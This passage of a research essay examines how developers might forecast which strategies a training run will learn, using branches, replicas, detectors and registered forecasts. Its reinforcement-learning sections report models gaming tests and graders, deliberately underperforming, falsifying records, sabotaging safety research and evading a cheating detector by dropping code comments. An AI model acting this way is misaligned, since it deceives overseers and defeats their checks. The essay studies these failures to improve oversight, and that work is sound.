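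Ten shortened branches might therefore end with the same rule only because the cooldown limited how far they could diverge. Using the same shape as the main run's planned cooldown would help, but it wouldn't replace the training that the branches skip. A developer could measure the remaining error on small models by branching from their runs at different points, cooling the branches down early, and counting how often they end with the same rule as the complete run. None of the projects above did this.

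Some large projects also avoid cooldown branches by averaging checkpoints. The *Olmo 3* developers considered regular cooldowns prohibitively expensive for their 32B model, so they averaged the weights of four checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a similar method in a run of 25 trillion tokens. The evidence that this works for benchmark scores is fairly good. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that averaging checkpoints from a constant learning rate worked about as well as a real cooldown of 250 billion tokens.

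For forecasting which rule a run will end with, though, an average of its weights is a poor substitute for a set of branches. Averaging produces one model, which can't be used to estimate the odds of another outcome. If the run is swinging between two rules, the average also mixes weights from both phases, and there's no reason to expect the resulting model to resemble either possible ending.

### The price of ten branches

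If *n* branches start after a fraction *f* of the run and continue to its end, they cost *n*(1 − *f*) times as much as the run itself. Ten branches from the 90% point cost as much as one more full run, which would be $490 million at Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Ten branches from the 98% point would cost a fifth of that, or $98 million.

The later start takes less compute but leaves little to forecast. If a run takes 100 days, a developer at 98% can wait two days and test the finished model. Branches from that point are more useful for checking whether the result was due to chance in the last 2% of training. If the finished model follows a bad rule but some of the branches don't, repeating that last 2% might be enough to fix it.

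Each branch started at 90% of the run would take another ten days. Running ten of them one after another on the same chips would delay the main run by 100 days, and running them all at once would require ten times as many chips.

Even ten branches that all agree leave considerable uncertainty. Suppose each branch has a probability *p* of following a different rule. The probability that none of *n* branches does so is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the largest value of *p* that is still compatible with complete agreement satisfies:

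(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

With ten branches, *p* is about 0.26, so the developer can't rule out a 26% chance that the run will end differently from all of them.

| Branches, all in agreement | Chance of another outcome could be as high as | Cost from 90%, in full runs | Cost from 98%, in full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 3% | 10 | 2 |

The 26% is an upper limit, and the best estimate is lower. If the developer had considered every value of *p* equally likely beforehand, the estimate after ten agreeing branches would be 1 in 12, or about 8%. That may be good enough for deciding which data to use next, but not for ruling out a dangerous rule.

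Divided results give an even less precise estimate. If six branches learn to nest and four learn to count, the chance of nesting could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The developer learns that the outcome is not yet settled, which is valuable, but has only a vague idea of the odds.

Shortening the branches lets a developer afford more of them. The *Olmo 3* developers planned their pretraining around a corpus of about 6 trillion tokens, so a cooldown of 10 billion tokens is one six-hundredth of that. If branches of a frontier run could be proportionally as short, a hundred of them would cost about a sixth of the run, or $82 million for Grok 4. The statistical uncertainty would then fall to about 3%. However, the early cooldown could stop all hundred from learning a rule that the full run would learn later. They would then share the same error, and adding more shortened branches would make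 the developer more confident without correcting it.

### Replacing only the top of a model

Zhao and colleagues tried another way to get many runs out of one pretrained model. In two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, they replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones. Then they continued training all the weights on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture, which took far less compute than pretraining 80 models.

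The random restart lets these artificial siblings vary more than ordinary branches can, because part of the network has to relearn its task. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most versions of the smaller model scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score for guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around the level of guessing or better. The larger model did so consistently at 10%.

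The two groups differed mainly in whether they had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question. Models in the lower group didn't produce a valid answer, while most of those in the upper group did little better than guess. The training data were also too limited to restore the original model's MMLU performance. The experiment is good evidence that a random restart can divide models with similar training losses into distinct groups, but it doesn't show how often different seeds would have led the original pretraining to different rules.

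The artificial siblings also leave out most of the original variation. All 80 inherit the same lower layers, which may already favour one rule. For example, the predictive attention heads in Li and colleagues' question task are in lower layers, so every new run would start with them, although later training could change them.

A developer could replace more layers to remove more of this shared history. But this would also remove more of what the frontier model had learned, and the new runs would need more training to recover it. Replacing every layer would produce a true sibling, but it would require another full pretraining run.

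## Is the answer different for reinforcement learning?

Every reinforcement learning run for a model can start from the same pretrained weights, so a developer can repeat this stage with different seeds without repeating pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. At that share, 26 repeats would use less compute than another pretraining run. This advantage is probably shrinking, since they also report that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models.

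These siblings branch off at the end of pretraining, so they can't show what a model with another pretraining seed would have learned. The starting model can matter a lot. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gave several models the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks that allowed cheating. On a separate programming test afterwards, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated at a rate of 38% and Qwen3-8B at a rate of 17%. But those two models differ in much more than their seed.

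Reinforcement learning also differs from pretraining because the model generates its own training data. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm compares their rewards:

*a*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Attempts with a positive *a*ᵢ become more likely, and those with a negative one become less likely. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts at a hard problem fail, and one passes because the model tampered with the tests. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the tampering attempt's *a*ᵢ is about 3.9. If eight of the other attempts had solved the problem honestly, it would be only 0.9. If no attempt passes, every *a*ᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. An exploit therefore can't be reinforced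 until the model happens to try it, and it is reinforced most strongly on problems that the model can't yet solve.

### A one-in-a-million exploit

Let *p* be the probability that an attempt uses a particular exploit. The probability that a run finds it at least once in *n* attempts is:

*q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in a million, the results are:

| Attempts in the run | Chance of finding the exploit | Chance that two seeds differ |
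|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 2% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 17% |
| 1 million | 63% | 47% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 0.01% |

As with skills that only some seeds learn, seeds differ most when each run has about a 50% chance of finding the exploit. Longer training raises that chance, so seeds that disagree after a short run can agree after a long one. If the chance of finding the exploit is about one in a million per attempt, a developer who trains ten small replicas for 10,000 attempts each has a 90% chance of never seeing it, even though a run of ten million attempts would almost certainly find it.

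Real experiments span this range. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small models on programming problems. Their 325 runs averaged about 59,000 attempts each, which gives a run a 6% chance of finding such an exploit. The largest run by Khatri and colleagues included at least 15 million attempts.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that *p* stays the same until the model finds the exploit, but training could easily change *p*. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) measured how varied a three-billion-parameter model's approaches to mathematics problems were across 16 attempts. The measure fell from 1.71 after 100 training steps to 1.45 after 200. If *p* also fell, for example by halving every 100,000 attempts, even an endless run would have only an 18% chance of finding the exploit. Some seeds would then find it and others never would, however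 long they trained.

It also assumes that one discovery is enough to make the exploit common. If each discovery only doubled *p*, the model would need about a million attempts to find the exploit once, 500,000 more to find it again, then 250,000, and so on. The exploit would become common after about two million attempts on average, still early in a run of ten million. But if honest solutions earn the same reward and become common first, training may never reinforce the exploit much.

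Long runs could also differ in *which* exploit they learn. Suppose one exploit appears twice in a million attempts and another appears once, and the model learns whichever it finds first and not the other. Two-thirds of long runs would then learn the more common exploit and one-third the other, so a developer would still want sibling runs to estimate these odds.

Finding no exploit in a small run is weak evidence that a large run will contain none. If 100,000 attempts contain no exploit, *p*, the chance of an exploit on each attempt, could plausibly be as high as three in 100,000. At that rate, a run of ten million attempts would contain 300 exploits on average. To be 95% confident that the large run had less than a 5% chance of finding the exploit, the developer would need about 600 million attempts without one, 60 times as many as in the large run. The agent in a small run may also be too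 incompetent to cheat. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) found no reward hacking in pilot runs of at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million steps in the original experiment, and warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, is testing a way to estimate *p* with less compute. The researchers write the beginning of a chain of reasoning that leads towards an exploit, calculate how likely the model is to produce that beginning itself, and have the model complete it many times. If the model would produce the beginning once in 100,000 attempts and a tenth of the completions use the exploit, this beginning alone contributes one in a million to *p*. The researchers can estimate this from a few hundred completions, but they have to think of the exploit first.

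An experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* by Jose and Stastny (2026) fits the discovery account. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and the prompt included hints about how to cheat. Some runs learned to cheat in nearly every attempt, and others never did. In other runs, they first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that discussed reward hacking and presented it as acceptable. Nearly all of these runs were cheating after 10 to 15 steps. The documents probably made the model more likely to try the exploits, so results varied less between seeds. Each condition had only four or five runs, too few to measure precisely how likely a run is to learn to cheat.

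### How much do sibling runs differ?

Few studies repeat reinforcement learning runs on language models and report behaviour as well as reward. In those that do, the spread between runs depends heavily on what the researchers measure.

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models with 7 and 32 billion weights to write programs, using three seeds for each of three ways of selecting the tests. Across seeds, the standard deviation of the share of problems solved was at most 0.5 percentage points for the larger model and about 0.7 to 1 for the smaller one. The kinds of mistakes were also fairly stable. For example, with the strictest test selection, the larger model's programs exceeded resource limits 17.3% of the time, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Because the results varied so little between seeds, a developer could have learned most of this from one run.

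*Why2Speak* (2026) found much less agreement. It compared a reward for accuracy with one for faithful reasoning, with three seeds for each, and measured how strongly the models' behaviour depended on their reasoning.

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| Faithfulness | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

The effect in each run was statistically significant, but with the accuracy reward its sign depended on the seed. Someone who trained one model with each reward could have concluded that the faithfulness reward worked better (seeds 1 and 2) or that the accuracy reward did (seed 3).

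In ordinary fine-tuning too, the seed can have no effect on one behaviour and a large effect on another. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three models fine-tuned with different seeds all reasoned in Greek every time, as intended, but the share of answers that left out the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%.

### Reward is predictable from a single run

A developer who only wants to forecast reward may not need siblings. Khatri and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to the early part of a run and extend it:

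*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / [1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)*ᴮ*]

Here *C* is the compute used so far, *R*₀ is the starting score, *A* is the ceiling, *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the score rises. Suppose *R*₀ is 20%, *A* is 60%, *C*ₘ is 4,000 GPU-hours and *B* is 2. The score is 40% after 4,000 GPU-hours and 52% after 8,000, and the curve predicts about 58% after 16,000.

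The researchers tested this on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they measured the model's average score on 1,000 problems held out from the training dataset, with 16 attempts at each. For a model with eight billion weights, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely matched the scores up to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. The ceilings from three independent runs of the same recipe agreed to within about 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1.

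This is good evidence that developers can forecast a run from its own data, at least with a stable recipe. But they have usually used a third to a half of the run's compute before they make the forecast. The method may also work less well outside mathematics. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that forecasts in mathematics were reliable up to twice the compute used for fitting, but that forecasts in coding and planning were more variable.

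A reward forecast can be correct and still miss a change in the model's strategy. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with a language model as the judge. In the runs with reward hacking, the judge's scores kept rising after a certain step while a cleaner measure of quality stopped improving or fell. A curve fitted to the judge's scores could have predicted them accurately throughout, and the developer would have mistaken the hacking for progress.

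### Forecasting when hacking takes over

Deng and colleagues tried to predict hacking itself before a run begins. In their main experiments, the prompt says that a function called `run_tests()` will check the program but doesn't show the function. A model can earn full reward by writing its own version that accepts a wrong answer. The researchers define onset as the step at which at least half of attempts involve hacking.

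Their simulator, SimHack, doesn't model the network's weights. For each programming problem, it keeps three probabilities, for a correct solution, a hack and anything else. At each step it draws random attempts from these probabilities, then updates them. In simplified form:

new probabilities ∝ *α* × old probabilities + *β*

The factor *α* strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and *β* adds new ones. Both depend on the attempts just drawn, including attempts at other problems, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on the rest. Suppose a problem has a 10% chance of a correct solution, a 2% chance of a hack and an 88% chance of anything else. If *α* is 1.5 and *β* is 0.01 for hacking, and the values for the other two outcomes stay at 0.10 and 0.88, the value for hacking rises to 1.5 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.04. The three values then add up to 1.02, so after rescaling,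 the chance of a hack is about 3.9%.

The researchers fitted these updates to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-weight model. They then simulated eight recipes for a four-billion-weight model 100 times each and compared the results with ten real runs per recipe. The recipes differed in problem order, learning rate and the number of attempts per problem.

| | SimHack | Five real runs of the same recipe |
|---|---|---|
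| Average error in median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation with real onsets across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Both columns measure error against five other real runs. The right-hand column is therefore also evidence of how much the seed matters, because the median onsets of two groups of five runs of the same recipe differed by almost a quarter on average. The left-hand column includes one recipe on which SimHack and the real runs both had zero error, almost certainly because no run reached onset and the researchers recorded the last step instead. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is about 12.9%, still much lower than that of five real runs.

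Some of the results match the discovery calculation. More attempts per problem could make hacking start earlier, as expected if the model has more chances to find the exploit, but onset is measured in training steps, and each step then contains more attempts. Putting easy problems first also led to early hacking. The researchers suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the exploit. But a model that hacked more before training could still reach onset later, so the starting probability isn't enough to forecast onset.

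In the most convincing test, the researchers used SimHack to choose four new problem orders and then trained real models with them, so the forecast clearly preceded the behaviour. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, one of which deliberately put the most hackable problems first. The forecast also took little compute. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, and one run of the larger model took 49.

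SimHack's forecasts describe a training recipe, so they can't show whether a particular run will start hacking earlier or later than is typical for that recipe. They also depend on having already seen the exploit. Before simulating the larger model, the researchers collected 1,024 attempts at each of 992 problems, about a million in total. If none of the attempts at a problem was a hack, the simulator used a small positive probability instead of zero. For an exploit that appears once in a billion attempts, that substituted value could largely determine the forecast.

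Early behaviour in a run also does not reliably predict later behaviour. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model with eight billion weights to pass programming tests by any means, but penalized it when a detector suspected cheating. With a fairly weak penalty, the rates of cheating under two different detectors were similar over the first 120 steps, at 30% and 39% of passing solutions. When the researchers continued six pairs of runs to step 360, cheating fell to zero with one detector and rose to 51% with the other.

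Reinforcement learning can also ruin a detector if the developer uses the detector in the reward. Jiang and colleagues penalized cheating with a detector that looked for suspicious words in the code. By step 240, the model had mostly stopped writing comments in its shortcuts, and the detector's AUROC had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, so it usually ranked honest solutions as more suspicious than shortcuts. Another detector, which read the model's internal states and wasn't used in training, still caught 96% of the shortcuts. A developer who builds a detector from small replicas should therefore be careful about using it as a penalty in the large run, because training against it could destroy the relationship that made it useful.

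### Two goals with the same reward

Reward hacking happens during training, so a developer can look for it there, but a generalization strategy may not show until the situation changes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives an early example from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent avoids obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so moving right earned the same reward as seeking the coin. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

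They report that this behaviour was consistent across multiple seeds, but don't say how many they used. A small change in the data mattered more than the seed. When just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them everywhere. As with the BERT models' errors on passives, new seeds alone would probably have made little difference.

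Even a measurement from inside the agent could have led to the wrong forecast. The agent had one component that chose actions and another, the critic, that estimated future reward. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, which suggested that the agent would stop there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it reached the wall.

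Language models can also learn the same exploit but behave differently in other situations. Jose and Stastny recount a 2025 experiment at Anthropic in which models that learned to hack programming tasks also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. In their own replication, misalignment rose as runs began to hack, but not in runs that never hacked. Among ordinary runs that hacked, their misalignment score, an average of ten measures of harmful or deceptive behaviour, ranged from 0.25 to 0.36.

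The models trained on documents that approved of hacking were a test of whether a developer could predict this effect in advance. After reinforcement learning, they were more misaligned than the ordinary hacking runs, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55. A developer might have expected them to learn to hack without becoming more harmful in general, because before reinforcement learning they described hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning. By contrast, when the researchers told ordinary models during reinforcement learning that hacking was acceptable, the models still learned to hack but scored about the same as those that never did. A developer could not have distinguished these outcomes by looking at the reward or the hacking rate.

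Sibling runs may also differ in whether reward hacking leads to wider misalignment. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the Anthropic experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. According to a summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models hacked consistently, but wider misalignment did not appear reliably across models or runs. None of these experiments predicted in advance which runs would become misaligned.

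A developer would also have to test the situations in which a problem would appear. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on tasks that encouraged cheating. The model still refused ordinary requests for help with terrorism, but it could be led to comply when the prompt said its answer would be graded and the grader was clearly visible. Testing a sibling run only on ordinary requests would not have revealed this.

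## How can a forecast about a single run be checked?

The simplest forecast is that a run will keep behaving as it does now. A developer tests the current checkpoint on inputs where the possible strategies disagree, and predicts that the finished model will follow the same strategy as the checkpoint. If a bracket model rejects 95% of improperly nested strings after 60% of training, the developer predicts that the finished model will use the nesting rule. This checkpoint baseline takes little compute and needs no sibling runs. Weight statistics, attention heads and branches are worth using only if they give better forecasts from the same checkpoint.

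The baseline works well when a run has settled and the rest of training resembles what came before. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) tested checkpoints from part of the reinforcement learning of the reasoning model o3. In one test, the model could falsify its answers to a survey about power-seeking. The rate of misaligned actions rose and fell over this stage but ended close to where it began.

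The same checkpoints would have been a poor baseline for forecasting the behavior of the deployed model, which had been trained further. In a test of whether the model would falsify records, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% at a late checkpoint to 0.7% in the deployed model. In a test of whether it would deliberately underperform, they rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

Researchers could write HANS because they had already thought of the word-overlap shortcut. If nobody has thought of a strategy, nobody can write inputs that test for it, either to look for it in the current checkpoint or to score a forecast about it later.

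A test may also fail to show what a checkpoint has learned. Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025), in *Fine-Tune on the Format First*, point out that small models and models without instruction training often can't handle multiple-choice questions, so their answers don't reliably measure what they know. Fine-tuning each checkpoint on the format first makes the test fairer, but the extra training could change the strategy that the developer wants to measure. If a run is still swinging between two rules, as some of Qin and colleagues' runs did, its latest result is a poor predictor of its final one.

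When a developer is choosing between runs, the baseline of keeping those with the best current accuracy favours fast starters. Among Städeli and colleagues' image classifiers that differed in architecture or settings, this baseline lost an average of 6.4 percentage points of accuracy compared with keeping the best run. Ranking the runs by their forecast final accuracy reduced the loss to 0.17 points. Most of the improvement came from the learning curve, which developers already record.

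### A warning before the behaviour appears

Before a behaviour appears, a measurement from inside the model can forecast better than the baseline. Howe (2026, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*) trained 30 two-layer transformers with different seeds on an artificial language containing repeated passages. All of them learned induction, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that followed it. The ability appeared suddenly, between steps 5,650 and 7,400 depending on the seed. Behaviour improved slightly beforehand, but this improvement was almost unrelated to when the ability appeared.

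Induction depends on one-back heads, which form earlier. The step at which a one-back head appeared had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the step at which induction appeared, and it gave a median warning of 975 steps. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe then tested the forecasting rule on new runs without changing it. Induction appeared within the predicted 300-step interval in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a different language.

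This is a forecast of when a run will learn something, which is easier to check than a forecast of whether it will. To check whether a run would learn induction, Howe needed runs that never could, and made them by removing the repetition from the data or a layer from the model. The rule gave no false alarms on these runs. But when Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, the rule gave a false alarm on all ten runs that couldn't learn induction. The heads that attend to the previous token had formed in those runs, but they were no longer a sign that induction was coming.

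Howe repaired the rule by requiring an early sign of the behaviour at the same checkpoint, which removed the false alarms. The fixed warning time also failed, because halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. A proportional rule, which predicts induction at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, was right on five new runs. Each repair required a group of runs with known outcomes, so someone with only one run could not have found out that the alarm was no longer informative.

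### How much is an alarm worth?

Suppose a developer uses small replicas to build a detector for a dangerous strategy. The detector flags 90% of the runs that learn the strategy (its sensitivity) and stays silent on 90% of those that don't (its specificity). If 5% of runs learn the strategy, then of 1,000 runs, 50 learn it and the detector flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 harmless runs. An alarm therefore means a 45 in 140 chance of the bad strategy, or 32%. In general, with sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and base rate *b*:

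P(bad | alarm) = *sb* / [*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)]

The detector may be less accurate on the large run than on the replicas:

| Sensitivity and specificity in the large run | Chance of the bad strategy after an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 90% and 70% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 50% and 90% | 21% | 2.8% |

If specificity falls to 70%, the main harm is wasted effort, because the developer investigates more harmless runs. A fall in sensitivity is more dangerous, because the developer would take the absence of a warning to mean a risk of 0.6% when the real risk was nearly five times higher.

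A developer can't detect either change from one run. A harmless run sets off a false alarm 10% of the time if specificity is 90%, and 30% of the time if it is 70%, so a single false alarm is compatible with both. Even with 30 large harmless runs, a developer who treated six or more false alarms as the sign of a worse detector would be wrong about 7% or 8% of the time. The developer would also need another way to know that the runs were harmless.

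### Testing on sizes the method has not seen

The closest available substitute is to treat the largest affordable models as if they were the frontier run. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) does this for a formula that uses a model's size and pretraining to predict the course of reinforcement learning. The researchers had models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million weights. They removed every run of one size, refitted the formula and predicted the missing runs. They take the error on the 680-million-weight models as their best estimate of extrapolation error, and expect at least that much error in their predictions at one and two billion weights.

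They also report low errors for models with 32 million and 410 million weights, which they had not used to fit the formula. This is a weaker test because both sizes fall between sizes they had used, while a frontier model is larger than all of them.

Holding out runs at random is an even weaker test. Naik and colleagues set aside 20% of their configurations before developing their predictor, and scored it on them once, at the end. This prevents researchers from adjusting a method until it passes, but the held-out runs came from the same range of settings as the rest. In the bracket experiment, predictions based on training settings passed that kind of test but were almost useless for a setting left out entirely. A useful test of a detector would fit it on small models, freeze every threshold, and apply it to several seeds at the largest size. Those seeds have to include some that learned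 each rule, or the test can't measure both kinds of error.

### Writing the forecast down first

A forecast is more convincing if its author publishes it before the outcome exists. Howe did this at each stage, and several promising results failed. One measure seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning before small networks grokked a task. On new runs it gave false alarms, and it had mainly been detecting which runs the experimenters had altered.

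In May 2026, another researcher registered predictions based on a theory about small transformers. According to the theory, a model keeps information in its internal state only if it needs that information to predict the next token. In a maze, the next step depends on the current position and the goal, so a model should have dropped the starting position by late in the path. But a probe identified the starting position 20% of the time in a trained model and 5% of the time in an untrained one. This 15-point difference exceeded the registered limit of 10 points.

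The researcher weakened the theory to allow for attention copying inputs forward even when the model doesn't need them, then registered a second test, on web-server logs. The new model retained the size of the first request, as the revised theory predicted. It also retained a running count of large responses, contrary to the theory's prediction. The difference from an untrained model was 22 points after a correction for position in the log, which exceeded the limit, again set at 10.

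The theory therefore failed both tests, although part of the second prediction was right. The failures are no evidence against any particular method for forecasting strategies, because the models had at most 13 million weights and the predictions concerned what the models represent rather than how they behave. But the failures do show that a theory gains little support from fitting results its author has already seen. Without the dated files, the researcher could easily have presented the revised theory as the original one.

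Frontier developers may not want to publish forecasts about unreleased models. They could instead publish a cryptographic hash of each forecast, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. *Small Enough to Know Everything* (2026) commits to doing this for its predictions about five families of tasks. A developer would also have to disclose how many forecasts it had registered, since otherwise it could hash several contradictory ones and reveal only the one that came true.

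### Many forecasts about one run

*Meta Models* (2026) registered a forecast for a large public run by Marin, an open project that trains language models. The forecast combined 77 checkpoints from four smaller runs with five measurements from the first 3.84% of the large run. The next 14 measurements of loss all fell inside the forecast's 90% intervals. Its average error was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for Marin's own formula. Without the large run's early measurements, the same method had an error of 0.079. The run then crashed at about 15% of training, and the forecast of its final loss remains untested.

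Fourteen successes out of 14 are only limited evidence that the intervals were right. Even if the measurements were independent, correct 90% intervals would contain all 14 about 23% of the time, so the result can't rule out intervals that are somewhat too wide or too narrow. And the measurements are far from independent, because they are successive points on one smooth curve. If the loss is slightly above the forecast at one point, it will probably be above it at the next.

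The same problem affects forecasts about different behaviours. If *n* forecasts have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

*n*ₑ = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

With 100 forecasts and a correlation of 0.3, *n*ₑ is about 3.3, and using 1,000 forecasts would barely raise it. One unusual feature of the run, such as a numerical fault or a change in the data, can make all the forecasts wrong at once. Agreement among branches has the same limitation, because the branches share most of their history.

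Independent evidence has to come from more runs, so a developer gathers it by scoring forecasts for one model after another. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always forecasts a 5% chance of the dangerous strategy would average 0.048 in the long run. Someone who uses the detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity, and forecasts 32% after an alarm and 0.6% otherwise, would average 0.036.

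This difference could take a very long time to show. There's a 60% chance that none of ten successive models learns the strategy. In that case, the person who always says 5% scores 0.0025, while the one with the detector averages about 0.010 because of false alarms, so the better forecaster would look worse. It makes more sense to practise on outcomes that vary often, such as which of two harmless rules a model learns, though a good record on those wouldn't prove that the method works for a rare and dangerous outcome.

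### Replaying open runs

Published checkpoints allow a faster test. A forecaster fixes a rule, makes a forecast at each checkpoint in order, and only then looks at the finished model. This is safest when nobody has yet measured the outcome, because the final scores of open models are well known and can influence the choice of rule. The forecaster also must not standardize early measurements with statistics from later checkpoints.

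Howe replayed runs from Pythia and two generations of OLMo. In all of them, one-back heads formed before induction appeared. In OLMo 2, the heads were present at one billion tokens and induction was not. The next checkpoint examined was at 21 billion, so the length of the warning is very uncertain. In five sets of Pythia checkpoints, induction appeared at the same point, about 2.1 billion tokens, so there were no differences in timing to forecast.

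Howe concludes that public checkpoints can't be used to test forecasts for individual seeds, because there is only one run per configuration. The PolyPythias runs, which van der Wal and colleagues used to show that training maps become predictive only late in a run, are an exception and the best available for a replay. But the largest PolyPythias models have 410 million weights, and only two of the runs failed.

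The public checkpoints from larger open runs don't cover the start of training, where an early forecast would be most useful. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, found that Pythia models began to learn word forms, such as plurals and tenses, by about 100 million tokens. They couldn't check when OLMo 3 began to learn them because its developers had released no checkpoints from that early in training.

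### What developers disclose about their checkpoints

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic proposed auditing models at several points during fine-tuning. Some results from such tests now appear in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes testing throughout the later stages of training, but most of the published scores come from the final snapshots.

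One exception is a measure of how often the model mentioned a grader that its instructions hadn't mentioned. Anthropic divided reinforcement learning into six parts and found that the rate stayed fairly constant after separating the tasks by type and length. The checkpoint baseline would have worked well here. Outsiders can use published series like this one to check forecasts, but they would need them for many more behaviours, including some that changed during training.

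A tested checkpoint can also differ in ability from the released model. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released.

Forecasts are also harder to score because developers act on what they find. If a checkpoint looks dangerous and the developer changes the training data, a good final model doesn't mean that the warning was false. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes a related objection to system cards. If a developer runs the same tests on many snapshots and adjusts training until most of them pass, the released model will pass most of them because it was trained until it did. Its scores are weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) saying which alignment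 tests it had built after training. Those tests can't have guided the run, so they are better for scoring a forecast.

*we need 3rd party training run assessments*, an essay by a researcher at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, proposes that outside evaluators test intermediate checkpoints and review a record of each intervention and its cause. The author thinks it more likely than not that, if a model learned to scheme, detecting this would be feasible at some point in later training and much harder in the final model. In the o3 results, for example, falsified records fell to 0.7%, but the model also stopped reasoning openly about how it was being graded. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether it had become better aligned or had only stopped expressing such thoughts. A forecast that the model would keep its earlier motives can't be scored until someone can tell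 which happened. A record of interventions would at least show which forecasts no longer applied because the developer had changed the run.

### Earlier models as a comparison group

A developer with no sibling runs, which differ only in seed, can still compare a new model with its predecessors. Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with every model it had released since Claude Opus 4.6. On a large group of programming tasks, the earlier models earned reward by cheating in 0.12% to 0.44% of attempts, and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 0.06%. That is clearly below the earlier range, but Anthropic cautions that each model trained on a different mix of tasks. The gap could come from differences in the data, the method or the tasks, whereas a similar gap between sibling runs would be a fact about the run.

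Limiting the comparison to shared tasks removes some of this ambiguity but can hide new problems. On a fixed set of older tasks, Anthropic's classifier detected no cases of Mythos 5.1 misusing or searching for credentials. Over the model's full training mix, which included newer tasks, the rate was 0.43%, including attempts the model abandoned.

Weaker predecessors and small replicas can also miss a strategy altogether. Some of Anthropic's computer-use tasks rewarded the model for guessing passwords, and the company later found that about half of these training environments encouraged hacking or made it easy. It had checked them with older models that weren't capable of finding some of the hacks.

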